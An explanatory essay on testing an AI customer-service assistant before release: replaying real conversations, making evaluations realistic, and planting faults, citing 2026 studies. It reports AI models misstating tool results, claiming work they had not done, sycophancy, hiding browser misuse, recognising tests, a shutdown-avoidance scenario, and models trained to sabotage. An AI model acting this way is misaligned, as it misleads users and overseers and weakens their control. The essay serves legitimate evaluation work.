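To replay a conversation, the shop cuts it off just before one of the assistant's replies and has the new version write that reply instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI in five steps, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

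1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, picks users' messages at random, and deletes everything after each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. A grading model labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for live use.
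5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's results. The list did not include general sycophancy, but it did include two closely related behaviours: reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

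The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treated as false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
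| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The top row is closest to the shop's false refund confirmations. Its live rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5% of it. The bottom row, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", had the worst forecast, 21 times too low.

On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.75. When the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For forbidden content, the researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replay got the direction right for 12 of 13 such changes, while the difficult prompts got 7 right, about as many as guessing would.

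Replay did less well against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and the researchers' preregistered statistical test showed no overall advantage. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but the old rate was usually closer in the nine where it changed less. Replay is still useful because a deployer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

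Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. Because the model was the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, and if it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shop should therefore replay conversations through the same prompt, search and filters that its customers use.

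The forecasts and the live rates also came from the same grading model. If it misses three-quarters of false confirmations, both figures will be far too low, but the forecast will still look accurate. The shop still has to correct for the grading model's errors or check announced refunds against the payment records.

Replay can also turn up faults that nobody is looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common misbehaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

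### Fewer signs of a test

Replayed conversations give a model little reason to suspect it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by how often its written reasoning mentioned being in a test. It did so in 1.20% and 26.80% of samples in two groups of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in live traffic.

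A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the researchers also showed the transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of runs in every traditional set as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of live conversations as tests. On these two measures, and on a third for reasoning about oversight, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for live ones.

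### What replay leaves out

In a replayed conversation, the customer is replying to the old assistant. If the old version agreed to sixty days as soon as she mentioned it, she had no reason to argue, so the replay can't show whether the new version would give in if she did. The shop still needs its test cases with insistent customers. OpenAI's researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several further messages in their early experiments, but an assistant that gives in only under pressure could be an exception.

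Tool calls are harder to replay than text. The new version must not pay real refunds, and the order it looks up may have changed since the original conversation. The shop's traces record what each tool returned, so the replay can return the same results, including a timeout from the refund tool. About 500 conversations a month include such a timeout, so the shop would have a good test for false confirmations without inventing any cases.

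If the new version calls a tool that the old one didn't, the recording has no result to return. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent, so they had another model write the missing results. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

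Detecting rare faults requires very large samples. The researchers calculated that about 700,000 live conversations would let them rule out any new misbehaviour that occurred more than about three times in 100,000, as long as their audit noticed everything that came up at least ten times. By the same calculation, replaying a whole month of 50,000 conversations would let the shop rule out only new faults more common than about one in 2,500, a rate that would affect twenty customers a month.

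Privacy rules also limit what a company can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats and business customers. For technical reasons, it left out conversations with attachments too. If the shop excluded attachments, its replay would never include a photo of a broken kettle or a photo with a hidden instruction. The shop also has to replace names and addresses with realistic invented ones.

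A new product has no conversations to replay. Nobody asks about returning a mattress in the month before the mattresses go on sale, so the replay will miss that fault, as the golden set did. Before its first launch, the shop could replay emails that customers sent to its staff, although people may write differently to a chatbot. OpenAI's researchers tried something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Borrowed conversations are better than none, but the shop shouldn't base a close decision on them.

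### Tests inside the real software

Testers who have to invent a scenario can still use real materials in it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and making up the tool results. They gave the testing model real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. A judge saw pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and had to pick the real one. In tests for cheating, it wrongly chose the test 4.6% of the time without these materials and 32.8% with them.

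The tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. How realistic a test seems also depends on its scenario. In one where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge almost never mistook the test for real use, even with the genuine materials.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran the tested model inside real coding products, including Claude Code. Their software intercepts the messages between the product and the model, so the prompts and tools are genuine but the events are invented. The share of comparisons in which the test passed as real rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to rule out chance, and most of the tests were still easy to recognise.

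In a separate experiment, the researchers had a copy of the tested model criticise each invented message and suggest how to make it more lifelike. This changed which faults the tests found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed. Realism may not be the only cause, because the realistic tests were also longer and so gave the models more chances to make these mistakes. Still, a shop that tests for sycophancy and false reports with crude scenarios could easily underestimate how often they occur.

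Chat tests have proved harder to improve. The post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a tool that made individual messages harder to tell from real ones but did not produce long, realistic tests for sycophancy. The way the story unfolded and the harmful situations in it still made the tests recognizable as tests.

The shop owns its production software, so it can test a complete copy rather than an imitation. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the public version of the coding-product method, similarly recommends testing inside the production software to learn how a deployed agent behaves, and using the simpler set-up for custom scenarios and broad comparisons between models.

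### Planting faults

Programmers have long used *mutation testing*, which means damaging a program on purpose to check its tests. They make a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and run the tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that the altered program is a *mutant*, and that the tests kill it if they give different results than they did on the original. A mutant that survives points to a weakness in the tests. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed.

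In a language model feature, testers can make these changes to the system prompt, the tools or the permissions. The changes in *AgentAssay* (2026) include deleting an instruction from the prompt, adding irrelevant text and reordering the instructions. A good set of tests should fail when an instruction is missing but still pass after a harmless reordering.

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, tried the method at Fiverr Labs on four agents, including one for customer support. A model rewrote each agent's prompt to contain a plausible mistake, such as skipping the identity check, and Rehan used a separate question to confirm that the mistake changed the agent's behaviour. For the first versions of the agents, the tests caught an average of 86% to 100% of the faults that did. The faults they missed were specific enough to act on, such as a data assistant making up numbers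 and an on-call assistant skipping its instruction manual. However, another model wrote the tests from a specification that listed the planted faults, which may have made the faults easier to catch.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, found much larger gaps. They planted 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating agents and ran three simple test suites modelled on common practice. The suites caught only 40% to 56% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool, because ordinary requests seldom lead an agent to try something forbidden. A careful team's tests might do better. But if an engineer at the shop accidentally removed the $100 limit from the refund tool, the feature would still pass a golden set that contained only $60 refunds.

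The study most relevant to the refund assistant is *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted faults in simulated customer-service agents and tested the agents only through the chat. On average, the tests caught 28 of 32 faults in the agents' instructions but only 17 of 29 faults in their tools. In the retail agent, some tool faults had no visible effect because the agent worked out the correct value from the conversation. The researchers planted only faults that could show in the chat, and they point out that no test of this kind can detect a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund.

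### A blind trial at the shop

The shop can run a similar trial with the faults it already knows about. An engineer who did not write the tests makes forty faulty versions of the assistant and ten unchanged copies, all connected to the practice payment system. A colleague runs the normal tests on all fifty without knowing which are faulty, and decides whether each is fit to release.

For a factual error, the engineer might change a number in the assistant's copy of the policy. For sycophancy, she could tell the assistant to accept whatever the customer says about the policy. Milder versions would do so only when the customer is upset or repeats herself. For false confirmations, she could tell the assistant to announce a refund after calling the tool, without waiting for the result. To imitate the mattress problem, she could add an invented product to the practice shop and leave its returns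 page out of the search. She then needs to ask each version a question of her own, as Rehan did, to make sure the fault is active.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Version of the assistant | Rejected by the normal tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 10 |
| States a wrong fact about the policy | 9 of 10 |
| Accepts the customer's wrong claim about the policy | 1 of 10 |
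| Announces refunds that failed | 2 of 10 |
| Lacks the terms for a new product | 0 of 10 |

The tests caught nine of the ten factual errors but only one of the ten sycophantic versions. If they were equally good at finding both, a gap this wide would occur about once in 900 trials, so ten versions of each are enough to show the weakness. The tests also rejected one of the ten unchanged copies, so their rejection of one sycophantic version is no evidence that they can detect sycophancy.

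The shop should keep these rates separate, because the combined rate depends on how many faults of each kind the engineer plants. The tests caught 12 of the 40 faulty versions overall, or 30%. If the engineer had planted 100 versions with factual errors and 10 sycophantic ones, and the tests had caught the same share of each kind as before, the combined rate would have been 83%.

To find out why a faulty version passed, staff can read its test conversations. If no customer in the golden set insisted on a wrong policy, the assistant never had a chance to give in, and the set needs pairs of neutral and insistent wordings of the same question. If the assistant gave in and the judge passed the reply, the judge needs better instructions or a copy of the policy page. If the judge failed the reply but the version passed overall, the shop needs a separate pass threshold for these cases.

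In a blind trial at Anthropic, overall scores hid clear faults in the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who used Petri and read some of the transcripts identified all five correctly within two hours. Petri's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but those transcripts were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, and the shop's staff could do the same for every release.

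The shop can also test the people and judges that monitor live use. Lin and colleagues altered one reply in each of 89 good transcripts to state a wrong value or skip a required step, and their judge caught about 74 of them. The shop could slip twenty altered conversations into the 500 its staff read each month. If staff noticed five, they would be catching roughly a quarter of such faults, and the shop could use that rate to estimate how many real faults they miss.

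### Why planted faults may be easier to find

People can plant only the faults they think of, and a team that can imagine a fault has often already written a test for it. The mattress problem was hard to catch because nobody had thought of it. Having an outsider plant the faults helps, but outsiders are also limited to the faults they can imagine.

Planted faults also tend to be stronger than natural ones. The saboteurs at Anthropic had no training in hiding what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was sabotage. If an assistant is told to believe every customer, it will give in nearly every time, so a few insistent customers in the golden set will expose the fault. If a natural fault makes the assistant give in only 5% of the time, twenty such cases have a 36% chance of missing it. The engineer should therefore plant some weak faults along with the obvious ones.

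The way researchers choose faults can raise the score further. Rehan left out faults that the probing question could not trigger after five attempts, and notes that some of these may have been real blind spots. Kiele, Saad and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, report that faults made by fixed rules are often trivial or redundant. They instead show a language model the existing tests and ask it for a fault that would pass them. This is a good way to find gaps in the tests, but it can't produce a fair catch rate, because the model is asked only for faults that the tests miss.

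Tests miss some planted faults for harmless reasons. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) points out that an altered version may differ from the original on only a few inputs and be about as accurate, in which case a test can tell them apart only by luck. Staff should check that a missed fault would hurt a customer before they write new tests for it.

In ordinary software, planted faults can be realistic. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) notes that faults written by language models often make the same tests fail as real faults do. Planted sycophancy may be less realistic, because real sycophancy usually comes from a model's training and may look quite different from the effect of one added instruction. A low catch rate is therefore strong evidence that the tests have a gap, but a high catch rate is weaker evidence that they don't.

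The most realistic faults to plant are those that have already reached customers. When the shop finds a fault in live use, it can save that version of the prompt, documents and tools and include it in the next blind trial. If the model maker has since withdrawn the model, the shop can still keep the faulty conversations and check whether its judge now marks them as failures.
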